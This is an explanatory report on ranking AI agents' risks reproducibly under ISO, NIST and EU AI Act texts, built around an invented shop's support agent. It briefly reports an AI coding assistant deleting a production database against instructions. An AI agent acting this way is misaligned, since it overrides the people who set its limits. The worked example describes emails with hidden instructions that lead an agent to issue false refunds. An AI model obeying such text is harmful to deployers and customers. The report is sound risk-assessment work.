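# How to rank the risks of AI agents reproducibly, and what standards and laws leave open

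## What it means to rank an agent's risks reproducibly

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps towards a goal. Organisations use agents to answer customers and to write and run code. An agent that can send money or alter records can also pay the wrong person or alter the wrong record, so standards, laws and official guidance tell organisations to identify and prioritise their agents' risks. Most of these texts do not say how to rank the risks so that a second assessor would produce the same order. Two competent teams can therefore assess the same agent under the same framework and fix different things first.

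Risk analysts in the chemical industry have measured how much such teams' results can differ. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared seven European teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams shared the plant's documents, a site visit and a set of common assumptions. Six teams estimated how many times a year each accident would occur, while the seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each one. All six ranked the rupture of a tanker truck's tank as the least likely accident. The seventh ranked it among the most likely, because one or two failures could cause it. Lauridsen and colleagues thought the count gave too little information to compare with the other results, since it left out how good each barrier was.

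Even among the six, the estimates varied widely. For one ten-inch pipe, they ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Yet the six largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. Their shared approach kept the rankings similar, at least for likelihood, which is only half of a risk.

Assessments of computer systems differ too. In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), three practitioners examined the same health analytics company. All three flagged the same four leading risks, but only one flagged a badly configured firewall, after doing extra research on the company's supplier.

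### A worked example

Our example is an online shop whose customer-support agent handles 10,000 tasks a month. The agent reads email, issues refunds, writes to the customer database and keeps memory across sessions. The shop and its numbers are invented, but such products exist. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports on one from Amazon Web Services. The company that developed the agent and put it on the market is its provider. The shop, which uses it in its own operations, is the deployer. They hold different evidence, since the provider has its own tests and the deployer has the logs of what the agent did.

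The shop wants to put four problems in order.

| Scenario | What happens | Times a month | Harm each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An email with hidden instructions triggers a false refund | 5 | 150 euros |
| B | The agent discloses another customer's data | 1 | 3,000 euros |
| C | The agent deletes records in bulk | 0.01 | 400,000 euros |
| D | The agent wrongly refuses a valid refund | 50 | 40 euros, possibly falling unequally on some groups |

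Each row the shop ranks is a risk scenario, which describes one path from a cause to a harm. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a reason for working with whole paths in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for federal information systems. Some weaknesses do no damage until something has exploited another weakness. Hidden text in an email costs the shop nothing unless the agent that reads it can also pay out money.

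Likelihood is how often the shop expects a scenario to occur, per task or per month. Impact, or severity, is how bad the harm is if it occurs. An assessor without figures like those in the table often uses an ordinal scale, say from 1 to 5. The values on this scale show only order, so the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 4 to 5. B might score 4 for impact and C 5, although C costs more than a hundred times as much.

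Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the shop required an employee to approve every refund, the residual part of A would be the false refunds that the employee failed to catch. Two teams would be scoring different things if only one of them took the employee's review into account.

Two teams can disagree about the ranking even if both read the table correctly. Sorted by how often they occur, the scenarios run D, A, B, C. Sorted by the harm each time, they run C, B, A, D, the exact reverse. A team that ranks by frequency and one that ranks by severity would therefore start work at opposite ends of the list.

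### Reproducible is not the same as valid

A ranking is reproducible when separate assessors, given the same facts and method, reach nearly the same order. NIST similarly defines reproducibility as the ability of different experts to get the same results from the same data. A ranking is valid when it matches the actual size of the risks. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) also distinguishes these two properties, calling them reliability and validity.

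Reproducibility and validity can exist without each other. Suppose the shop adopts the rule "sort by times a month and ignore everything else". Every assessor who can read the table will write D, A, B, C, so the rule is reproducible, but it always puts the 400,000-euro deletion last. Now suppose a support manager with ten years' experience of complaints ranks the four scenarios by their actual cost to the shop. Her ranking is valid, but she followed no procedure that others could repeat, and when she leaves, her successor may produce a different order with equal confidence.

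The condition "given the same facts" matters because some apparent differences of judgement between assessors are differences in what they have read. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, measured agreement between panels of judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on whether an item could be assessed at all was 0.79 when two panels worked from the same file of evidence and 0.57 when they worked from different files.

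### The five elements of a complete method

A prioritisation method is a stated procedure for ranking risk scenarios or sorting them into classes for action. A complete method has five elements: the unit ranked, defined scales, a combining rule, a decision rule, and evidence that assessors agree. If any element is missing, assessors can follow the other four exactly and still get different results.

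Teams have to agree on what counts as one risk before they score any. One team might list "an email manipulates the agent" as a single risk. Another might split it into false refunds, leaked addresses and altered orders, each of which looks smaller and ranks lower. At the ammonia plant, the teams based their figures for the ten-inch pipe on lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some ignored that the pipe was in use only part of the time. Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have the same problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites work by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon on six rating agencies, whose scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in what the agencies covered contributed 38% of the divergence.

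Scales need definitions because people interpret ordinary words differently. Lauridsen and colleagues found that "likely event" and "catastrophic event" meant different things to different teams. A written rubric helps but does not eliminate disagreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published rubric to score 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. If each level represents ten times as many euros as the one below, a one-level difference can reverse the ranking of two risks.

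Definitions also have to settle some value judgements, such as how much worse it is to wrongly refuse a 40-euro refund if most of the wrongful refusals fall on customers who write in a second language. Better data will show whether that happens, but not how heavily to count it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found disagreement over who is vulnerable to AI risks, which is largely a matter of fact, and over who should bear responsibility for them, which is largely a matter of value. A method cannot remove the value judgement, but it can record one answer for every assessor to apply.

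A combining rule turns the separate ratings into one result. The shop's two teams produced opposite lists because they had no such rule. They had the same unit and the same figures, but each sorted by a different column. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) similarly found little agreement among the prominent scoring systems for software flaws, and traced this to their different definitions of risk. One measures how severe a flaw is, another predicts how likely attackers are to exploit it, and a third weighs what it would mean for a particular organisation. NIST includes a rule for combining values in its account of a documented risk model, but supplies none with the model in its own guide.

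A decision rule then determines which risks the organisation treats now, which it accepts, and which it stops considering. Most of the ammonia teams cut every scenario in the lowest consequence category, however often it might occur. Applied to the shop, that rule could remove D, the most common of the four failures and the only one that may involve discrimination. A team without the rule would keep D and might well start with it.

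A rubric that looks precise can still fail in use, so agreement between raters has to be tested in a trial. In a trial for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight raters filled in 21 defined properties for each threat without choosing an overall severity. The severity bands derived from their answers matched those of the original rater in 111 of 120 cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found much less agreement among three experts who rated the responses of mental-health AI. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and for reasons of clinical principle. The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two results, since it is easier to agree on the technical properties of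 a threat than on what a machine should say to someone in distress. High agreement also does not make the severity bands valid, because raters can agree on a band that has little to do with eventual losses.

### Why agents are harder to rank than systems that only write text

A person usually reads the output of a system that only produces text. If a chatbot drafts a wrong refund decision, an employee can catch it before any money moves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the human reviewer as a backstop and points out that an unattended customer-service system has none, so its output is the final action.

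The damage that action can do depends on more than the model. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes action-space from autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The shop can change either one without changing the model. If it removes the permission to delete more than one record at a time, the risk from C almost disappears, while the risks from the other three scenarios stay the same. If it requires an employee to approve refunds, A becomes rarer, but the risk from C stays the same. Two shops that buy the same agent can therefore have different top risks, so neither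 can simply copy the provider's ranking.

IMDA treats the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in impact, and autonomy as a factor in likelihood. It lists access to external systems under both, because an agent can leak data to an outside system and can also be attacked through one. Assessors need to agree on where to count this access, or one of them may count it twice.

Agents also work in chains of actions, where an early error can grow. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much stock. A list of risks could record the invented figure as the scenario, or the surplus stock, or both. Chains also make the agent's behaviour less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents based on 15 models, released up to mid-2026, five times on each task. One set of tasks simulated airline customer service, including refunds.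 Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and across runs they tended to choose similar actions in a different order. Two teams that each watch a single run may therefore accurately report opposite results. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, so A and D are plausible.

Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can reschedule a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The harm from such a deletion depends on the backups as much as on the agent. If one assessor assumes that the shop can restore its records by the evening and another assumes that it cannot, their impact scores for C will differ widely.

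An agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. An instruction hidden in an email in March can stay in memory and trigger a refund in April, during a task that contains nothing suspicious. A team that reviews tasks one at a time will miss this path. Stored personal data also makes B worse, since the agent may carry one customer's details into a conversation with another.

Other agents add paths to harm that nobody designed. In an example from IMDA, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. In the shop, that pairing could produce D, where valid refunds are refused, even though each agent did its job. An assessor who looked only at the support agent would find no fault, and the shop might be unable to inspect the other agent if it belonged to a payment company.

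The ranking can also go out of date without any decision by the shop. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers don't always publish a list of changes when they update hosted models, and they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with one Claude model passed every test and then failed a security test the next day.

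Rabanser and colleagues found clear gains in safety but little gain in consistency across model releases, so an update may shrink one of the shop's risks, leave the others unchanged and thereby alter the ranking. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AGENT-RISK* that an undeclared change to the model behind a fixed name makes earlier records unrepresentative. The shop therefore needs what NIST calls repeatability, the ability to repeat an assessment later so that it can be compared with the earlier one. If the shop ranks its risks in January and again in June without recording the method and the model version, it cannot tell whether the risks have changed or only the assessors' judgement.

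## What the ISO standards and the NIST framework require on ranking

An organisation that needs a ranking method will probably look for one in a published standard. The main standards are voluntary and come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and NIST. Under these standards, organisations should assess their risks, set limits and decide what to treat first, but each has to settle most of the five elements of a ranking method itself.

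### The general standards for managing risk

ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), applies to any kind of risk in any organisation. It offers advice rather than requirements, and ISO does not treat it as a certifiable standard. Its process is to identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them and then treat them. Treating a risk means reducing, sharing, avoiding or knowingly keeping it.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which leaves open what counts as one risk. It notes that people usually express risk through sources, events, consequences and likelihood, but one event can have several causes and consequences, and can itself be a source. The shop could therefore enter either the email with hidden instructions or the false refund as the event, and the choice would change what it ranks.

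ISO leaves the choice of scales and combining rule to the organisation. Before the assessment, the organisation should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, and account for combinations and sequences of risks. Considering sequences is useful for an agent whose early errors grow in later steps. The organisation may describe likelihood in general terms or in numbers, and it needs to work out a level of risk only "where appropriate".

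The organisation also sets its own decision rule. It evaluates risks by comparing the results with criteria that reflect its values, objectives and resources. The outcome can range from doing nothing further to reconsidering the objectives. ISO advises setting the criteria at the start and amending them if necessary. Amending them makes sense when a law changes, but the advice also lets a team raise a limit after seeing which risks exceed it.

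Under ISO 31000, a treatment plan should show the order in which the organisation will carry out its treatments. The standard gives no rule for producing this order, which need not match the size of the risks, because ISO also advises weighing a treatment's benefits against its cost and effort. Removing the agent's permission to delete records in bulk would probably take an afternoon, so the shop might deal with C first, wherever it ranked.

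ISO recognises that differences of opinion and bias can influence an analysis, and advises organisations to document these influences and report them to decision-makers. It also calls for the outcome to be "validated at appropriate levels of the organization". A manager's approval would satisfy that advice, even if no second team repeated the analysis.

ISO plans to replace the 2018 edition with a third edition. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

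An organisation that wants a procedure can turn to IEC's *Risk management* (2019), also known as IEC 31010 and issued jointly with ISO. It describes about 40 techniques, from brainstorming and fault trees to game theory, with their uses, benefits and limitations, and includes a chapter on choosing among them. Many of these techniques come with scales or a combining rule, but the user still has to choose one. BSI, the British standards body, cautions that "no recommendation is made as to the efficacy of any given technique" and leaves users to check that their choice is appropriate and reliable. IEC suggests that organisations which must assess risks for compliance would benefit from "formal and standardized" techniques, but many of the 40 fit that description.

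The ranking can depend on the choice of technique. The catalogue lists both value at risk and conditional value at risk, which describe losses in a bad period. The shop's value at risk at the 95% level is the monthly loss it would exceed in only 5 months out of 100. Scenario C, in which the agent deletes records in bulk, occurs in about 1 month out of 100, so it barely changes this figure. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in those worst 5 months. One of them would include a 400,000-euro deletion, which adds about 80,000 euros to the average, far more than any other scenario adds. A team would therefore rank C last by its contribution to value at risk but first if it used conditional value at risk.

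The catalogue also includes the likelihood-impact grid, a table that classifies a risk by its likelihood and impact levels. IEC groups the grid with techniques for recording and reporting, not with those for evaluating the significance of a risk, such as Pareto charts and risk indices. The responsible committee's list, IEC's *Risk assessment standards*, still showed the 2019 edition in August 2026.

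Neither standard is specific to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, is. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice where AI requires it. It recommends an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and close attention to risk at project level, and warns that past data may be scarce because the technology is new. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, which should help two teams find the same risks.

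ISO/IEC 23894 adds no AI-specific guidance on the principle that matters most for reproducibility, which is ISO 31000's principle that a structured and comprehensive approach "contributes to consistent and comparable results". Its AI column has only the entry "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018" for this principle. ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that the word "risk" often causes confusion because some international standards count both good and bad deviations from an objective, while others count only harm.

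### The AI standard that auditors certify

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Both the agent's provider and the shop could adopt the standard. Auditors can certify an organisation against it because it sets requirements. Slovenia's standards body adopted the 2023 text unchanged in November 2025.

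Clause 6.1 contains most of the requirements that bear on ranking. The organisation must set risk criteria that help with "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". It must assess each risk's potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, "where applicable, the realistic likelihood". It must also determine the levels of risk, compare them with the criteria and "prioritize the assessed risks for risk treatment".

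These requirements specify the steps and whose harm counts, so the shop could not conform by counting only its own losses. In scenario D, it would also have to consider the customers who did not get their money and whether some groups fared worse than others.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the content of each step open. A note leaves it to the organisation to "first adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context", so the unit can vary. The standard sets no levels for likelihood or impact and gives no formula for combining them. The words "where applicable" leave room to rank some risks by their consequences alone. The organisation must write its own decision rule. According to the introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can combine other frameworks, other standards and their own experience.

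ISO/IEC 42001 goes further than ISO 31000 on the fifth element, evidence that assessors agree. It requires a process in which repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". This comes close to requiring reproducibility and validity, but it is hard to enforce. None of the three adjectives is among the 26 terms the standard defines, and the standard sets no level of agreement and requires no trial with two assessors. "Repeated" could refer to two teams in the same week or to one team in January and again in June. A method that only its inventor can apply might pass under the second reading, which is closer to what NIST calls repeatability. The requirement also applies to the design of the process, so a careful written procedure may satisfy it even if no two people have ever followed it and compared their answers.

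Clause 8.2 covers operation, after the planning clauses. According to Speeki, a compliance vendor, clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the process and document the results. Speeki also says the standard prescribes no particular method and accepts both qualitative and quantitative approaches, provided the organisation is consistent. NIST, comparing the standard with its own framework, matches clause 8.2 to the framework's provision on periodic review, so one ranking at launch would not be enough.

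ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard on assessing how AI systems affect people, seems to add little on ranking risks. When NIST matched the standard to the categories of its own AI framework, it put a dash beside the category on prioritising risks.

### NIST's framework for AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains numbered subcategories that describe outcomes. Organisations may choose among these subcategories, so an organisation could use the framework and skip the one on prioritisation. Four subcategories in the main chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), directly concern ranking.

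| Subcategory | NIST's wording | What the user has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | How much risk is too much |
| Map 5.1 | "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", based on expected use, past uses, incident reports, outside feedback or other data | The scales, and which data to trust |
| Measure 1.1 | Users select measurements "starting with the most significant AI risks" | Which risks are the most significant before anyone has measured them |
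| Manage 1.2 | Treatment "is prioritized based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods" | How much weight each factor gets |

The unit differs between rows, with Map 5.1 covering impacts and Manage 1.2 covering risks. The impact "customers lose private data" would cover every way the data could leak, which a list of risks might split into several entries.

Measure 1.1 calls for ranking risks before taking the measurements that could support the ranking. C occurs about once in eight years, so the shop's logs may not contain any examples of it. A team that judges significance from the logs would measure D and A first and might never measure C. NIST requires users to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, which would at least record the omission.

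Manage 1.2 adds resources to likelihood and impact, so two teams that agree on the size of every risk could still rank them differently if one has a larger budget. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the framework, describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining the two.

The same chapter states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Organisations should follow the limits in existing laws and sector rules, and define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. NIST's one decision rule is that development and deployment should stop if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance when severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Without a threshold for "catastrophic", one team could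 apply the word to the loss of the customer database while another, trusting the backups, rated the same loss as less serious.

NIST also suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that affect people or are trained on personal data. This could help the shop choose which systems to examine first, but it cannot rank A, B, C and D, because all four belong to the same agent.

NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable methods for measuring them. The developer and the deployer may use different metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own. Laboratory results may not match those in real use, and metrics can be too simple or easy to game.

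Systems that replace human work also need a human baseline, which NIST calls difficult to systematise. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests comparing a new AI system with whatever it replaces. The baseline can change a ranking. If the shop's employees used to refuse 45 valid refunds a month by mistake, a team that counted only the increase would enter D at 5 a month instead of 50.

The framework defines residual risk in two ways. *Framing Risk* uses the usual definition, the risk that remains after treatment, so the false refunds that employees fail to catch still count. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", so an assessor could leave out A by arguing that the shop has mitigated it.

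Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. They may catch mistakes that the developers missed. But they do not have to score the risks separately and compare results, so their involvement need not show whether different assessors would agree.

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions could affect the provisions on diverse assessment teams but would not add a scale or a combining rule. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In June its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed version 1.0 as under revision.

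### Two opposite rankings that both conform

Suppose two teams assess the shop's agent with the same four scenarios and the same figures, including the harm to customers. Both score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the scores, and treat any risk that scores 4 or more. They differ only in how they define the levels. Team 1 counts failures per month and uses the impact scale of the shop's large parent company. Team 2 counts failures per task, as a test laboratory would, and draws up an impact scale for a small shop.

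| Level | Team 1: likelihood | Team 1: impact in euros | Team 2: likelihood | Team 2: impact in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Under 10,000 | Under 1% of tasks | Under 100 |
| 2 | At least once a year, but less than once a month | 10,000 to under 1 million | 1% to under 5% | 100 to under 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to under 3 times a month | 1 million to under 10 million | 5% to under 20% | 1,000 to under 10,000 |
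| 4 | 3 to under 10 times a month | 10 million to under 100 million | 20% to under 50% | 10,000 to under 100,000 |
| 5 | 10 times a month or more | 100 million or more | 50% or more | 100,000 or more |

On Team 1's scales, D scores 5, A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 2. Impact hardly affects the ranking, since only C rises above the lowest impact level. On Team 2's scales, even D affects only 50 of 10,000 tasks, or 0.5%, so every scenario gets a 1 for likelihood, and likelihood does not affect the ranking. C scores 5, B scores 3, A scores 2 and D scores 1, which is the exact reverse of Team 1's order. Team 1 treats D and A, while Team 2 treats only C.

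Both teams can show that they followed the texts. They set criteria in advance, assessed likelihood and consequences, determined levels of risk, compared these with the criteria and set priorities. If either team repeated its assessment with the same facts, it would get the same scores.

An auditor might object that a likelihood scale that puts everything at level 1 does not give "valid" results. Multiplying frequency by harm gives an expected monthly cost of 4,000 euros for C, 3,000 for B, 2,000 for D and 750 for A. Team 2's ranking is closer to this order than Team 1's, but neither matches it. The auditor would have to supply this calculation, though, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it.

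### What the standards secure and what a certificate proves

The two teams would still have done useful work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management must assign responsibility for the management system, and designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. The organisation must also justify the safeguards it includes and those it leaves out. ISO 31000 adds that a treatment plan should cover who is accountable, what resources they need and when they expect to finish. The NIST framework holds executives responsible for decisions about risk and covers periodic review, monitoring after deployment and a way to switch the system off.

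Documentation also makes disagreements easier to resolve. If the shop's managers had only the two final lists, they might conclude that one team had misunderstood the agent. If they also had both sets of criteria, they could quickly see that the teams disagreed only about the scales.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that this kind of system exists and that the organisation uses it. According to Schellman, an audit firm, a certified organisation must have documented and carried out a process for assessing the likelihood and impact of risks and comparing the results with its criteria. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Risk Management* describes how auditors test this. Auditors question generic lists of risks that do not name particular AI systems, so an organisation that had copied its list from a template would probably struggle to pass. They also look for documented limits on acceptable risk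 and check that the treatment plan matches the list of safeguards.

None of these checks requires the auditor to rank the risks again. An auditor would have grounds to certify the shop on either Team 1's or Team 2's file, as long as the file passed the checks. The certificate is therefore good evidence that someone owns the ranking and has written down how they reached it, but weak evidence that another assessor would reach the same order or that the largest risk is at the top.

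A certificate's coverage also matters, because each organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. If the provider's certificate covers only developing the agent, the auditor may never have considered what happens once the shop lets the agent issue refunds and delete records.

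## What the EU AI Act and banking guidance require

The ISO standards and the NIST framework are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 6 sorts whole AI systems into risk classes, mostly by what they are for. Article 9 requires providers to assess and control the risks of each system, which is closer to the shop's task of ranking its four scenarios, but the requirement applies only to systems that Article 6 classes as high-risk.

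### How the Act classifies a system

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes the law's four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, lighter transparency duties on limited-risk systems, and none on the rest.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The second applies to stand-alone systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can extend it.

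The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission calls it "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Legislators considered how dangerous each use was when they wrote the list, so classifying an individual system doesn't involve estimating likelihood or severity again. If the shop required an employee to approve every refund or removed the agent's permission to delete records in bulk, the agent would stay in the same class even though its risks would change a great deal.

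Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare the ground for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify. Human involvement can help show that a task is narrow, but adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself to qualify a system. Providers assess whether their own systems qualify, under the supervision of national authorities. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), legislators provisionally agreed that providers must register even the systems they consider exempt, which would let authorities see who has claimed the exemption.

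### Why agents fit the classes badly

Classification by purpose works well for a program that only scores loan applications. It works less well for an agent that can read email, search a database and send messages, because the same software could answer customers one day and screen job applicants the next.

The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose by how the provider presents it. If the provider's documents describe the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Two identical agents can therefore fall into different classes because their providers describe them differently. Two assessors can also disagree about the same agent if one has read only the contract and the other only the website.

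Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission treats the parts as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with its architecture. For the shop, this inventory would show that the agent can pay refunds and change customer records, and a team would look for risk scenarios there anyway. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

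The European Commission has not created a separate class for AI agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, and calls the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, not on a shop that uses an agent built with the model. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

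The classification guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption.

### Classifying the support agent

The table shows how the test applies to the shop's current agent, and to the same agent if the shop also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments.

| Question | Refunds and customer questions | Instalment decisions added |
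|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? | No | No |
| Does Annex III list the intended use? | No | Yes, evaluating a person's creditworthiness |
| Does the Article 6(3) exemption apply? | Not needed | No, because it profiles customers |
| Is it high-risk? | No | Yes |

The answers in the middle column hold only if the provider sells the agent for customer support and clearly rules out high-risk uses. The product route is easy to dismiss because, under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

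The support agent is therefore not high-risk, although it can delete records worth 400,000 euros. Because the agent talks to people, the shop or the provider still has to meet any transparency duties that apply. But Article 9 does not require anyone to assess the four scenarios.

Besides changing the agent's class, the instalment decisions might require the shop to run the Article 9 assessment itself, because a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a provider. The original provider would normally have to share its documentation, known failure modes and technical access. Under the European Union's amendment, it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The shop could then have to estimate the likelihood of each scenario without the provider's test results.

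The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They will apply to stand-alone systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives both new dates. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay partly to late standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

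### What Article 9 requires of the provider

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking account of what it learns after the system is on the market. It must then adopt measures to control the risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must judge the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

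None of these steps ranks the risks. Article 9 does set an order for safeguards. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. But Article 9 doesn't specify which risk to treat first. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it gives no scale for either and no formula for combining them.

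Ranking risks may matter less under a product-safety law than it does for the shop. A provider that finds two unacceptable risks before launch has to reduce both, whichever ranks higher, while a shop whose agent already handles 10,000 tasks a month has to decide what to fix this week. But the provider still needs a reproducible way to decide which risks are unacceptable, or two assessors could disagree about whether the same agent may be sold.

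Article 9 does settle whose harm counts, and this changes the shop's list. By expected monthly cost, the order is C, B, D, A. Under Article 9, A matters much less because the shop itself loses the 150 euros. C also matters much less if most of its cost is rebuilding the shop's own database, except where customers lose something that affects their rights or safety. B exposes a customer's private data, and D may treat some groups worse than others, so an assessor who follows Article 9 would probably put B and D at the top. The article does not settle which of them comes first.

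If the shop used the agent to check customers' credit, it would also have its own duty as a deployer. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must describe who may be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight and the planned response if something goes wrong, but they do not have to rank the risks. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. A shared template should make assessments easier to compare, since deployers will answer the same questions.

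### The draft standard on risk management

A European standard could supply the method that Article 9 leaves out. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, the Act presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard counts as harmonised here only if the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, in May 2026.

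CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of that draft, is written mainly for providers and draws on established product-safety practice. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or data counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights, so the draft supports ranking B and D above A.

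The draft is more specific than ISO 31000 about what to assess. It separates the hazard, the risk scenario, the hazardous situation and the harm, and an annex explains how they relate. In scenario B, the hazard might be the agent's access to every customer's record. The agent could confuse two customers with the same name (the risk scenario), so that one customer's address ends up in the other's inbox (the hazardous situation) and the recipient uses it to harass them (the harm). Two teams that write down all four parts can see whether they are assessing the same path, which they couldn't do if they recorded only "data leak".

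The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse also suits agents. It includes intentional misuse, which would cover the hidden instructions in A. It also includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, which could cover D, where a revenue-protection agent pushes the support agent into refusing valid refunds.

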